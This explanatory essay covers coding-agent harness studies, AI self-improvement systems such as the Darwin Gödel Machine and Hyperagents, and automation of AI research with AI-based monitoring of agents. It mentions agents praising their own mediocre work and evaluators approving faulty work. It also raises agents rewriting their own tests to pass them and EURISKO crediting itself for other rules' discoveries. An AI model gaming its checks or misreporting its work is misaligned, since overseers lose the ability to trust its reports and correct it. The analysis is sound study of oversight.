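In 2023 a reviewer on LessWrong considered each prediction in the published debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and asked who would have been more surprised by the following 15 years. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, and slightly better for expecting AI to arrive before software copies of human brains. Hanson did better on whether AI systems could share what they had learned, whether a better design for one would help others, and how much computing power would matter. The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but that the sample was small.

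The verdict on computing power was the most damaging to Yudkowsky, who had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even from 1996. One commenter defended him by arguing that researchers in 2008 might eventually have invented the transformer if someone had sent them modern chips, but could have made quick progress on their own computers if someone had sent them the transformer paper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which makes quick progress on 2008 computers less likely.

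The verdict on sharing was more controversial. The reviewer noted that developers routinely adapt one trained network to new uses, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights. Others would have given this point to Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch. Averaging generally works only if both networks started as copies of the same network, and nobody can simply copy a single fact from one language model to another. So the convergence on transformers has not made learned knowledge easy to share between models.

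The reviewer declined to name a winner on whether a few insights would be enough. Yudkowsky had put the number at about ten. He later said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued it would be, but the reviewer searched the debate and found no clear prediction of that kind. The reviewer thought GPT-4 seemed to be the product of a hundred small improvements. A commenter disagreed, and bet that a system with extremely simple code would match GPT-4 within two or three years. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched GPT-4 by the end of 2024, but it used a new attention mechanism, low-precision arithmetic and hundreds of specialised subnetworks, so it does not really settle the bet in the commenter's favour.

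Another commenter suggested that a prediction was probably too vague to score if people can't agree 15 years later on what would have made it correct. This is especially true of predictions about how much human knowledge matters, a question the reviewer also left open. AlphaGo Zero supported Yudkowsky's view and GPT-4 supported Hanson's, and the reviewer thought the answer depended on which of the two systems future AI would resemble more. Models like R1 resemble both, since they learn first from human text and then by trial and error.

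## Do engineered harnesses matter less as models improve?

If Sutton's pattern applies to harnesses, each new model should need less help from its harness than the last. This mostly seems to happen for any given task. But developers keep giving models harder tasks, and on some of those the choice of harness still changes a strong model's score by 25 points or more.

### One turn of the loop

Other coding agents follow the same basic cycle as Claude Code. The harness has several jobs on each turn, roughly as Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues describe in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026):

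1. The harness puts together a text with its standing instructions, a list of tools, the programmer's request and everything that has happened so far. It has to send all of this every time, because the model keeps nothing between calls.
2. When the model proposes an action, the harness checks that it is allowed, runs it in a sandbox (an enclosed environment where mistakes do little damage) and adds the output to the history.
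3. If the history is getting too long for the model to take in, the harness trims it. It might move a long output to a file and keep a short preview, or have the model summarise everything except the last 20 messages.
4. When the model proposes to stop, a checker may review the work. The checker can be a set of tests, a person, or another copy of the model with different instructions. If it finds a fault, the harness adds the complaint to the history and the loop continues.

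Small choices in this loop can ruin a run. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined thousands of runs and found that models usually tried to repair their own errors, provided the harness reported clearly what had gone wrong. One harness, PI, sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a final command that never finished. Another, OpenHands, ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, 48 of them with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In one of these runs, Kimi had a complete design for a payment system but sent the faulty command four times, and the run ended with no code written. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

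SWE-agent, built at Princeton in 2024, was early evidence that interface design alone could raise scores. It gave GPT-4 a file viewer, search commands and an editor designed for a language model. With the same weights, GPT-4 fixed considerably more real software bugs using these tools than it did using an ordinary command line.

For a while more rigid designs did even better. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists scores for GPT-4o of 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of steps. As models improved, they scored higher with a simple loop. In mini-SWE-agent, which is about 100 lines long and comes from the group behind SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and the later Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%. Different teams reported these figures, so small differences mean little, but the order of events is what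 Sutton would have predicted.

### Anthropic's experiment

In 2026 an engineer at Anthropic tried to get Claude to build complete applications without human help and recorded which parts of the harness stopped being useful when a new model came out.

An earlier version of the harness ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too early as it approached its estimate of its context limit (the most text it can process at once). Summarising the conversation did not fix this, so the harness used context resets, in which one agent writes a handover file and stops, and a new agent starts from that file. Opus 4.5 mostly did not finish early, so the engineer removed the resets and used automatic summaries to handle long histories.

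A second weakness was that agents praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. The new harness therefore split the job among three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then built the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would and sent back any sprint that fell below a set standard. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on written criteria for finished work, 27 of them in one sprint.

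The evaluator needed several rounds of human correction before its results were acceptable. In early runs it found real faults but described them as minor and approved the work. In each round, the engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that differed from their own and rewrote its instructions.

One test was to build a program for making simple video games. Opus 4.5 on its own produced a program that looked fine, but when the engineer tried to play a game, nothing responded to the controls. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much. It planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game that worked, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

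The engineer then tried to simplify the harness. Removing many parts at once made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing them one at a time. Opus 4.6 came out in the meantime, and it did not need the sprints. It worked coherently for over two hours without them. The engineer kept the planner, because the generator attempted much less without it, and kept the evaluator, but had it review the work at the end instead of after every sprint. The evaluator was a waste of money on tasks that Opus 4.6 could do reliably alone, but it was still useful on harder ones. When the harness built a music production program, for about $124, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button recorded nothing.

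This is one engineer's account of a few applications, and the engineer also judged their quality. The model changed at about the same time as the harness, so Opus 4.5 might have managed without sprints as well. Still, the account shows more clearly than most benchmarks how a part becomes obsolete. The engineer concluded that the range of useful harness designs "moves" rather than shrinks as models improve, because better models make harder projects possible, and those need new kinds of support. The evaluator fits this conclusion well, but the conclusion also implies that the harness will matter less and less if the task stays the same.

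### Comparisons that disagree

Several studies have run the same model in different harnesses, and many find surprisingly little difference. In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex beat its own general-purpose harnesses. It measured each system's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when the system has a 50% chance of completing it. METR ran Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts and looks at the result. It ran GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe, which generates several possible actions and has other copies of the model rate them.

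METR then recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data to see how much of the differences between harnesses could be chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in only 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its result. METR points out that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering the user more help, even though there was no user.

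Newer models give similar results. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran 80 private programming tasks and found no average advantage for a company's own harness over a neutral one, with either Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5. For Opus, the effect may depend on the kind of task, since Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse on tasks in existing projects and almost 24 points better on contest problems, but Arjmandi divided the tasks this way after seeing the data. Dickson (2026), in *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost*, reports that researchers at Shandong University compared harnesses on nearly 500 tasks and found the most elaborate and the most minimal equivalent to within five points. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed which problems an agent solved about as often as rerunning the same agent did.

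Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested whether a harness gets better as its developers work on it by running 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, with the same model on the same 50 bug reports. Vaughan, in *Don't Blame the LLM*, reports that scores ranged from 23% to 39%, with no statistically significant upward trend. Token use nearly doubled. The model was fairly small and had ten minutes per bug, so features meant for long projects had little chance to help. Even so, the result is disappointing for a project that was putting out about ten releases a week.

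Other studies find large effects. Separately from their work on training efficiency, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models on a range of agent tasks. In the most extreme cases, changing the harness cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy by a factor of about 100, which they equate to roughly two years of falling prices. After they allowed for cost and the choice of benchmark, the harness explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the model did. However, most of their comparisons set a harness built for one benchmark against a single general harness, in which the model has to do everything by writing Python, and a different baseline could have given quite different results. They also warn that the specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks.

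Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled test in June on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models each tried 139 questions up to three times in three harnesses: ReAct; a design with a separate planner, actor and rater; and a design that writes a full plan before acting. Starace registered his predictions in advance, including that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness. Within the Claude family, this prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for the weakest model, 13 for the middle one and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6 points on the harder questions, so model strength alone doesn't determine how much the harness matters.

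Two features of this study probably exaggerate the value of elaborate harnesses. ReAct had different tools from the other two, so some of the 28 points may come from a worse way of searching the web. Starace also switched off the models' private reasoning to save money, so a written plan may have replaced thinking that Opus would normally have done by itself.

Li and colleagues left reasoning on and still found big differences between harnesses. They tested five recent models in four general harnesses. They also tested Claude Code and Codex, each with its maker's models. On hard command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 8 points in OpenHands but lost to it by 30 in PI. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long workflows that mix languages, found that Opus 4.8 did far better in Claude Code than in Codex. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 scored almost the same in all four harnesses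 tested.

The results for Claude Opus alone cover nearly the whole range of possible answers:

| Measured by | Model | Tasks | Results by harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Opus 4.5 | Software tasks of varying length | ReAct and Claude Code not clearly different |
| Arjmandi | Opus 4.8 | Private programming tasks | Neutral harness 50.0%, Anthropic's 48.8% |
| *PolyWorkBench* | Opus 4.8 | Long multilingual workflows | Codex 69.8%, Claude Code 92.3% |
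| Starace | Opus 4.7 | Harder GAIA questions | ReAct 56%, planner-actor-rater 84% |
| Li and colleagues | Opus 5 | Hard command-line tasks | PI 30.2%, Claude Code 49.2%, OpenHands 57.1% |

These results are easier to reconcile if a bad harness can hurt performance much more than a good one can improve it. METR compared elaborate harnesses with simple ones that worked, and found little difference. The large gaps often involve a harness that interferes with a particular model. PI's lack of time limits on commands does little harm to GPT-6 Astra, which sets its own limits on most commands. So a model can take over a job that other harnesses do for it, but an equally strong model from another company may not have learned to do so.

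Harnesses differ far more in token use than in success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Golev (2026) found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task between three open-source harnesses, although their success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. The run in the second harness also cost less.

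OpenAI had found the main reason a few months earlier, when its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did strangely badly on the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. After OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens.

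Retained reasoning may not fully explain Astra's performance. Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", which should have left little private reasoning to retain.

TNW's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, exaggerates the harness's role. The second harness contains no knowledge about the games. It gives the model a decent memory, using features that any OpenAI customer can turn on, and most people would also struggle if they forgot their reasoning after every move. Much of the improvement also came from the model, since Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, where Sol had scored 7.8%. TNW points out that much of the launch coverage compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, though those scores came from different harnesses.

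NVIDIA's results are better evidence for heavy engineering. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games. The harness prompted the agent to write a program that predicted how the game would respond to each action, correct the program whenever a prediction failed, and use it to search for good moves once it was reliable. NVIDIA later claimed 100% for Claude Opus 5 in another of its harnesses, compared with 30% for the model alone. The 30% matches the 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), but the 100% is for the public games, which developers can practise on, so it is not strictly comparable with the 30%.

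Astra then did most of this without NVIDIA's instructions on how to think about a game. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as compact rules, in a notation it had made up, and used them to plan. It still needed a memory to do this well.

### Whether stronger models need less

*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test. It ran five Qwen models and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength in both mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness. On bug repair, OpenCode's lead fell from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. With the strongest DeepSeek model, the two harnesses effectively tied, at 34.3% and 33.7%. The weakest DeepSeek model also gained little from OpenCode, and the middle ones gained most.

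When the task was to write an entire program from scratch, the pattern reversed. Weak models did no better in OpenCode, and only the newest models consistently did better. Hu and colleagues reasonably suggest that a model has to be good enough to use a complicated harness before it can benefit. If it gets much better still, it can do without the harness. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) likewise describes a harness as supporting weak models on simple tasks and making complex tasks possible for strong models. On this account, a harness helps most at some level of model ability, and that level is higher for harder tasks. The Anthropic engineer saw roughly this pattern with the evaluator.

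Hu and colleagues also switched off the models' private reasoning, so, as in Starace's study, the strong models may have needed more help than usual. Their tests of single components are still informative. When the strongest Qwen model wrote whole programs, a set of file tools added 4.6 points, and helper agents with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9. Helpers with general titles like "architecture design" made the results worse. Trimming the history lowered the score by 4.9 points because it removed details the model needed later.

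*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) found that some components serve a different purpose as models improve. Explicit planning made weaker models more accurate, but with stronger ones it mainly saved money. Ready-made tools helped models that were bad at using the command line, but models that were good at it did just as well with the command line alone, at lower cost. Trimming the history helped mostly by keeping runs from exceeding the model's context limit and crashing.

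*Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) gives a more optimistic reading of the trend, based on data published by the software company Ramp. GPT-6 Luna, a weak model, lost almost 10 points when moved to a generic harness. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model listed, lost less than half a point, and Opus 5.5 improved. But GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder lost only 0.8, though the two are about equally strong on a common index of ability, so how a company trains a model may matter as much as how strong the model is.

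### The exposed source of Claude Code

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code, which is roughly 512,000 lines long. That is more than 800 times as long as the 600-line program that can train a small GPT-2, and about 5,000 times as long as mini-SWE-agent. This seems at first to be strong evidence for Hanson, since one of the most successful AI products contains so much engineering.

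The line count shows that a company with one of the best models in the world still found a lot of ordinary software worth having. It shows much less about what the model needs, because it doesn't show what the lines do. Any commercial program needs code for logins, updates, different operating systems and a readable interface. Hu and colleagues divide a typical harness into twelve modules and study only five, because others, such as permissions and logging, mostly serve engineering purposes or act as outside constraints. If AI wrote many of the lines, the count doesn't measure human effort either.

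The comparisons above suggest that few of Claude Code's lines of code affect how well it programs. Hu and colleagues built a small harness by adding five components to mini-SWE-agent. With the strongest Qwen model, it scored 50.3% at writing whole programs, compared with 42.9% for mini-SWE-agent alone and 52.3% for Claude Code. The five components therefore provided about four fifths of Claude Code's gain over mini-SWE-agent. However, neither model in that test came from Anthropic, and Claude may benefit more from a harness that Anthropic built for it.

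Gundlach and colleagues speculate that this kind of fit could become a serious advantage. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, and nobody else can do both. Such an advantage would make a local takeoff somewhat more likely, because a rival that copied the harness would still lack the model trained for it. The evidence so far is weak. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code was the best harness for Claude on two of their three benchmarks, but Codex was never the best for GPT-6 Astra. Harnesses also spread easily. Several of the main ones are open source and work with models from many companies, which is the kind of exchange Hanson expected.

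### Which parts bear on an explosion

Researchers at the University of Illinois, Meta and Stanford divide an agent into the model's own abilities, the infrastructure around it, and the code it writes as it works, according to The Decoder's *New review paper argues code is how AI agents think and act*. The reason for each piece of infrastructure also matters for an intelligence explosion. The Anthropic engineer started from the principle that every component reflects an assumption about something the model can't do. Context resets and sprints fit this principle, but a permission check doesn't, because it guards against things the model is able to do.

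Harness parts that make up for a model's weaknesses are unlikely to hold back an intelligence explosion for long, since a better model may not need them. They could hold it back longer if only people can work out how to provide that help, as when the engineer tuned the evaluator. Models can already build some harnesses themselves, although *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) found the models' revisions unreliable.

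A model also needs access to tools and resources, however intelligent it is, but providing that access usually takes little engineering. A command line lets a model use every other program on the computer, and mini-SWE-agent provides one in about 100 lines of code. The resources a model would reach through the command line, such as several thousand chips for a training run, are scarce, and so is permission to use them.

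Records are similar. Astra's two scores suggest that even a very strong model does much worse with a poor memory, so this part of the harness probably won't become obsolete soon. But the same way of storing and summarising history can be used for more than one task and by the next model. The need for memory would slow the loop only if better models needed new kinds that were hard to invent.

Better harnesses could also speed up an intelligence explosion, mainly by lowering costs. If a research agent needs a tenth as many tokens to do the same work, a company can run ten times as many agents on the same chips. Gundlach and colleagues found 100-fold savings, which would then be very significant, but most of those savings come from replacing an unsuitable harness, which a company can do only once. They have too little data over time to tell whether harnesses are steadily improving, and the Qwen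 Code releases are a discouraging example. Higher average scores can also be misleading. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) warns that an optimised harness may make an agent more reliable overall but worse at the hardest problems, which are probably the ones that matter most for AI research.

Sandboxes, permission checks and spending limits are the parts of a harness most likely to slow an intelligence explosion, and the least likely to become unnecessary as models improve. A more capable model can do more damage, so there is more reason to restrict it. But the AI can work without these parts, and would often get more done. They will slow it down only as long as people keep them, and a company afraid of falling behind might remove them.

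## Can AI build and improve its own components?

AI systems can already rewrite their own harnesses, speed up the code that trains them and improve the chips they run on. In the best-known cases, though, people still supplied the test for whether a change was an improvement. Anthropic reports that its models now do much of the engineering in its own AI research, but people there still decide which problems matter.

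### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites part of itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove this about a real AI system, since a new testing tool might help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with trial and error. Their system starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model, a command line and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files. It then repeats this cycle 80 times:

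1. The system picks a parent from an archive of every working agent so far. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. Following a fixed procedure, a language model studies the parent's results on a coding benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child tries ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising children go on to a longer test.
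5. Any child that still works joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system had learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace a short piece of text instead of the whole file. It also learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. SWE-agent had introduced similar hand-designed file tools a year earlier.

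Two further experiments tested whether self-improvement was responsible for the gains. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only the latest working agent instead of an archive of earlier ones, so one bad change made the next improvement harder. The archive helped because progress wasn't steady. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's before a later descendant scored higher than all its ancestors.

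However, the gains look larger than they were because the starting agent was deliberately basic. When Zhang and colleagues tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both harnesses, it scored 19% in the original and 59.5% in the one evolved over about two weeks. But the same model has scored 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that people wrote in about 100 lines. The comparison is rough because the sets of tasks differed, but it suggests that most of the 40-point gain came from fixing a poor harness.

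The model's weights, the benchmark, and the rules for keeping and selecting agents stayed fixed throughout. The system could in principle rewrite its model's training code too, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because training a model takes so much computing power.

### Rewriting the procedure for making changes

The Darwin Gödel Machine can get better at improving itself because the benchmark measures coding, and editing its own code is a coding task. Improvement in most other skills wouldn't have this effect. For example, an agent that got better at writing poetry would be no better at rewriting its own software.

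*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents what is probably the strongest published successor. A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. One part does the task, and the other rewrites both itself and the first part, so it can also change a poor method of diagnosing failures.

One test was to predict whether AI conferences had accepted or rejected papers. The hyperagents' score rose from 0% to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing human-designed reviewer. The zero is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. If half the papers had been accepted, an agent could have reached about 50% by learning the format and guessing.

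In another test, the agents wrote reward functions, the formulas that score a learning system's performance, for a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on rewards for walking forward, then had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. Most found that the robot should jump instead of just standing tall. Their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.348 for a reward that directly used the quantity being measured.

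The original Darwin Gödel Machine had a median score of zero on both tests. After people rewrote its fixed procedure for each task, it scored 59% on the paper test and 0.348 on the robot test. The hyperagents scored higher, but not by a statistically significant margin, so they had replaced a piece of human engineering with something about as good. On ordinary coding tasks, their extra freedom brought no clear benefit.

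The improvements also carried over to new tasks. When Zhang and colleagues had the evolved hyperagents build a grader for Olympiad mathematics, they produced much better graders within 50 attempts, while the original version typically made no progress. The evolved versions had added a lasting memory and a record of which changes had worked. This is fairly direct evidence that a system can get better at improving itself. But the models and tests stayed fixed, as did the selection rule in the main experiments, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have shown accelerating improvement.

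Other successors change different parts of the loop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by how productive its descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools for itself while working on a task.

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) argues that letting a system change more of its own parts can, in principle, raise the limit on what it can achieve but not lower it, because the system could always leave those parts as they were. In practice, the system may change parts it should leave alone. EURISKO, for example, could edit its own control loop, and every edit caused a bug.

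### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, improves other programs instead of its own harness, but some of those programs help train the models it runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A programmer supplies instructions, a first version of the program and an evaluator that scores new versions. AlphaEvolve takes earlier versions from a database, has language models change them, runs and scores the results, and adds the best correct programs to the database. It also keeps some variety in the database so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early.

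Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports several savings from this process:

- A new rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.
- A better way to divide up large matrix multiplications made one part of the code for the Gemini models 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- FlashAttention, a low-level program that many transformers rely on, became up to 32.5% faster.
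- A change to an arithmetic circuit removed unnecessary bits, and Google put it into a forthcoming AI chip after checking that the circuit still gave correct answers.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the Gemini result is a feedback loop, but the gain from each cycle is tiny. The 23% speedup cut total training time by only 1%, which means that part of the code took up about 5% of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Faster training also doesn't automatically make the next model better at finding such savings. AlphaEvolve had a larger effect on engineers' time, reducing this kind of optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments.

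A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, which had previously taken people months. It also cut unnecessary data writes in one of Google's main databases by 20%. The company reported these results itself, about a product it sells, and disclosed little about failed attempts. Even so, a scheduling rule that has run in Google's data centres for over a year is better evidence than a benchmark score.

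This record fits Hanson's view that progress consists of many small gains, but it doesn't support his case for a broad takeoff, because one company made these gains with one general system and can keep them to itself.

How much human work AlphaEvolve needs depends on the problem. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 50 open mathematical problems and set up most of the experiments within hours. One problem was to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, so a program can score an answer by checking the arrangement and counting the spheres. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They often learned what they had left out of their instructions only when they saw the first results.

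### Who decides what counts as better

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that none of this amounts to the process Good described. Even when a model takes part in an evolutionary loop, people define the range of possible programs, the measure of success and how a program can change. He adds that people conceived every major advance in AI architecture between 2023 and 2025.

Of the three kinds of human control, control over the measure of success is much the strongest. People chose the measure in all these systems, and none of the systems could have determined that SWE-bench was the wrong thing to optimise. Control over how changes are made is weaker, because Hyperagents can already rewrite their own method of making them. The range of possible programs is also less restricted than it sounds, because the Darwin Gödel Machine works in Python, which can express any program,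 although the fixed model limits which ones it will find. El Louadi also claims that every such experiment levels off after one or two cycles, but the Darwin Gödel Machine was still finding better agents after 56 cycles.

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) reply to part of this objection in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. They ask whether an AI system with fixed weights must run out of improvements. Their answer depends on the system's reachable set, which is the set of changes to a program that the model can make with its current harness. They compare the model to a craftsman's hands and the harness to the workshop, where better tools let the same hands do more without making them more skilful. For example, an agent might write a reusable script for testing changes in isolation. With the same weights, it could then make changes that it previously couldn't check.

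They argue that if the reachable set is fixed, improvement has to level off, and that it can continue at a steady rate only if the set keeps growing. The proof is short. Let *V* be a program's quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and let *η*ₜ be the gain in round *t*. Quality can't go above 1, so

*η*₁ + *η*₂ + *η*₃ + … ≤ 1 − *V*₀

where *V*₀ is the starting quality. If a program starts at 0.6, all future gains together can add up to at most 0.4. A gain of 0.05 per round could last for only eight rounds, so the gains must eventually shrink towards zero. In the other case, every round brings a gain of at least some fixed amount *c*. After *T* rounds the total gain is at least *cT*, which eventually exceeds any ceiling.

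To apply this to a frozen model, they assume that a better harness can enlarge the reachable set and that each set of weights has an ultimate ceiling. If so, the system will eventually level off, but it might improve a great deal first. They conclude that safety audits should look for changes to the harness as well as to the model.

The paper's algebra is correct, and a proof-checking program verified it. But it doesn't prove that the reachable set makes the difference. The first half of the proof assumes only that the score has a maximum. With such a score, gains must shrink even if the reachable set grows forever, and the second case can never happen. The proof therefore separates scores that have a maximum from those that don't. The paper acknowledges that assuming a maximum is the difficult part.

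An agent's ability can also grow a lot while the gains in its score shrink. Suppose its chance of failing at each step of a long job falls from 10% to 5% to 2.5%. Its success rate per step rises by 5 points and then by only 2.5, but the average number of steps until its first failure doubles both times, from 10 to 20 to 40.

The assumption that a frozen model has a ceiling is also weaker than it looks. A harness can include other programs, even another AI. A frozen model with a command line and enough chips might train a successor and hand the work over to it, without changing its own weights. If this is allowed, the original model may still have a ceiling, but it could be too high to matter.

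The paper's experiments don't settle the question either. In one, Claude models had four rounds to fix each of 55 bugs. The stronger model's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.068 to 0.029 over the later rounds, but a solved bug leaves nothing to gain, so some decline was inevitable. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, changes also tended to get smaller as a session went on, but the same was true of 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools existed.

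A better test would keep the model fixed, add tools one at a time, and check whether the agent could then solve bugs it had failed to solve in many earlier attempts. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed this experiment but did not run it. The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors show that a new harness can raise a frozen model's score, but not whether the agents reached new solutions or found old ones more reliably. The model's strength probably matters too. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues cite work by Xue and Yang in which a strong model that designed its own improvement process beat pipelines with prescribed steps, while a medium-strength model did worse than the pipelines.

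Their argument is therefore a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks frozen weights rule out recursive improvement. It is a weaker answer to El Louadi's point about the measure of success, since a larger choice of programs is little use without a way to tell which are better. An agent that can rewrite its own tests might make them easier to pass. EURISKO did something similar when one of its rules assigned itself credit for other rules' discoveries.

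### Automation inside the laboratories

The large AI companies have much more computing power than the teams behind most of these experiments, and can change their models as well as their harnesses. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's codebase (Fortune, 2026). The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. Anthropic also said that its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

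These figures measure who wrote the code but don't show who decided what it should do. An engineer who describes a feature in two sentences and accepts a thousand lines from Claude has still made the main decision. Writing code also takes much less work now, so people may ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. The company could therefore get far less than eight times the value from eight times as much code.

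In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that it rates research and engineering work on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no person involved. The levels that matter most at present are:

| Level | What it means | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of the work under close human direction | Over 90% at this level or above |
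| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, plans, builds and tests a solution, and puts it into use without people | None in any area measured |

In February the share at AL4 was below 1%, so the rise was very fast if the ratings are reliable. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic says it used its own models to make them. A model that misjudges how much of a job an AI did could make the same mistake across thousands of jobs. Outsiders can't check for such mistakes without access to the records, although Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators.

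Epoch AI used the public code of OpenAI's Codex to estimate how much time AI saves the engineers who build it. Three AI models estimated how long each change by 41 core contributors would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of the contributors' working days included changes that would have taken more than 24 hours in total by these estimates, up from 2% a year earlier. No one could do that much alone in a day, so AI was presumably doing a lot of the work. However, the models' estimates varied widely, and Epoch AI treats the result as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

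### What people still do

People still help judge results, and at Anthropic this has become a constraint on engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces code faster than people can review it. A company can reduce people's workload by letting AI do the checking, as Anthropic already does when it monitors its agents for dangerous behaviour. About 30,000 agents work on its main internal platform at any time. Its monitoring system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review by AI, and only about 50 of these reach a person, according to Mint.

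Adding more AI reviewers won't necessarily catch more mistakes. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents from one family of models on the same 55 bugs. On 42% of the bugs, most of the agents failed, and on at least one, all of them did. The researchers also argue that choosing the best of several answers can't beat the best single agent. That is true for one problem but not for a collection. If one agent solves the first five of ten problems and another solves the last five, choosing the better answer each time solves all ten, provided a person or a test can recognise it.

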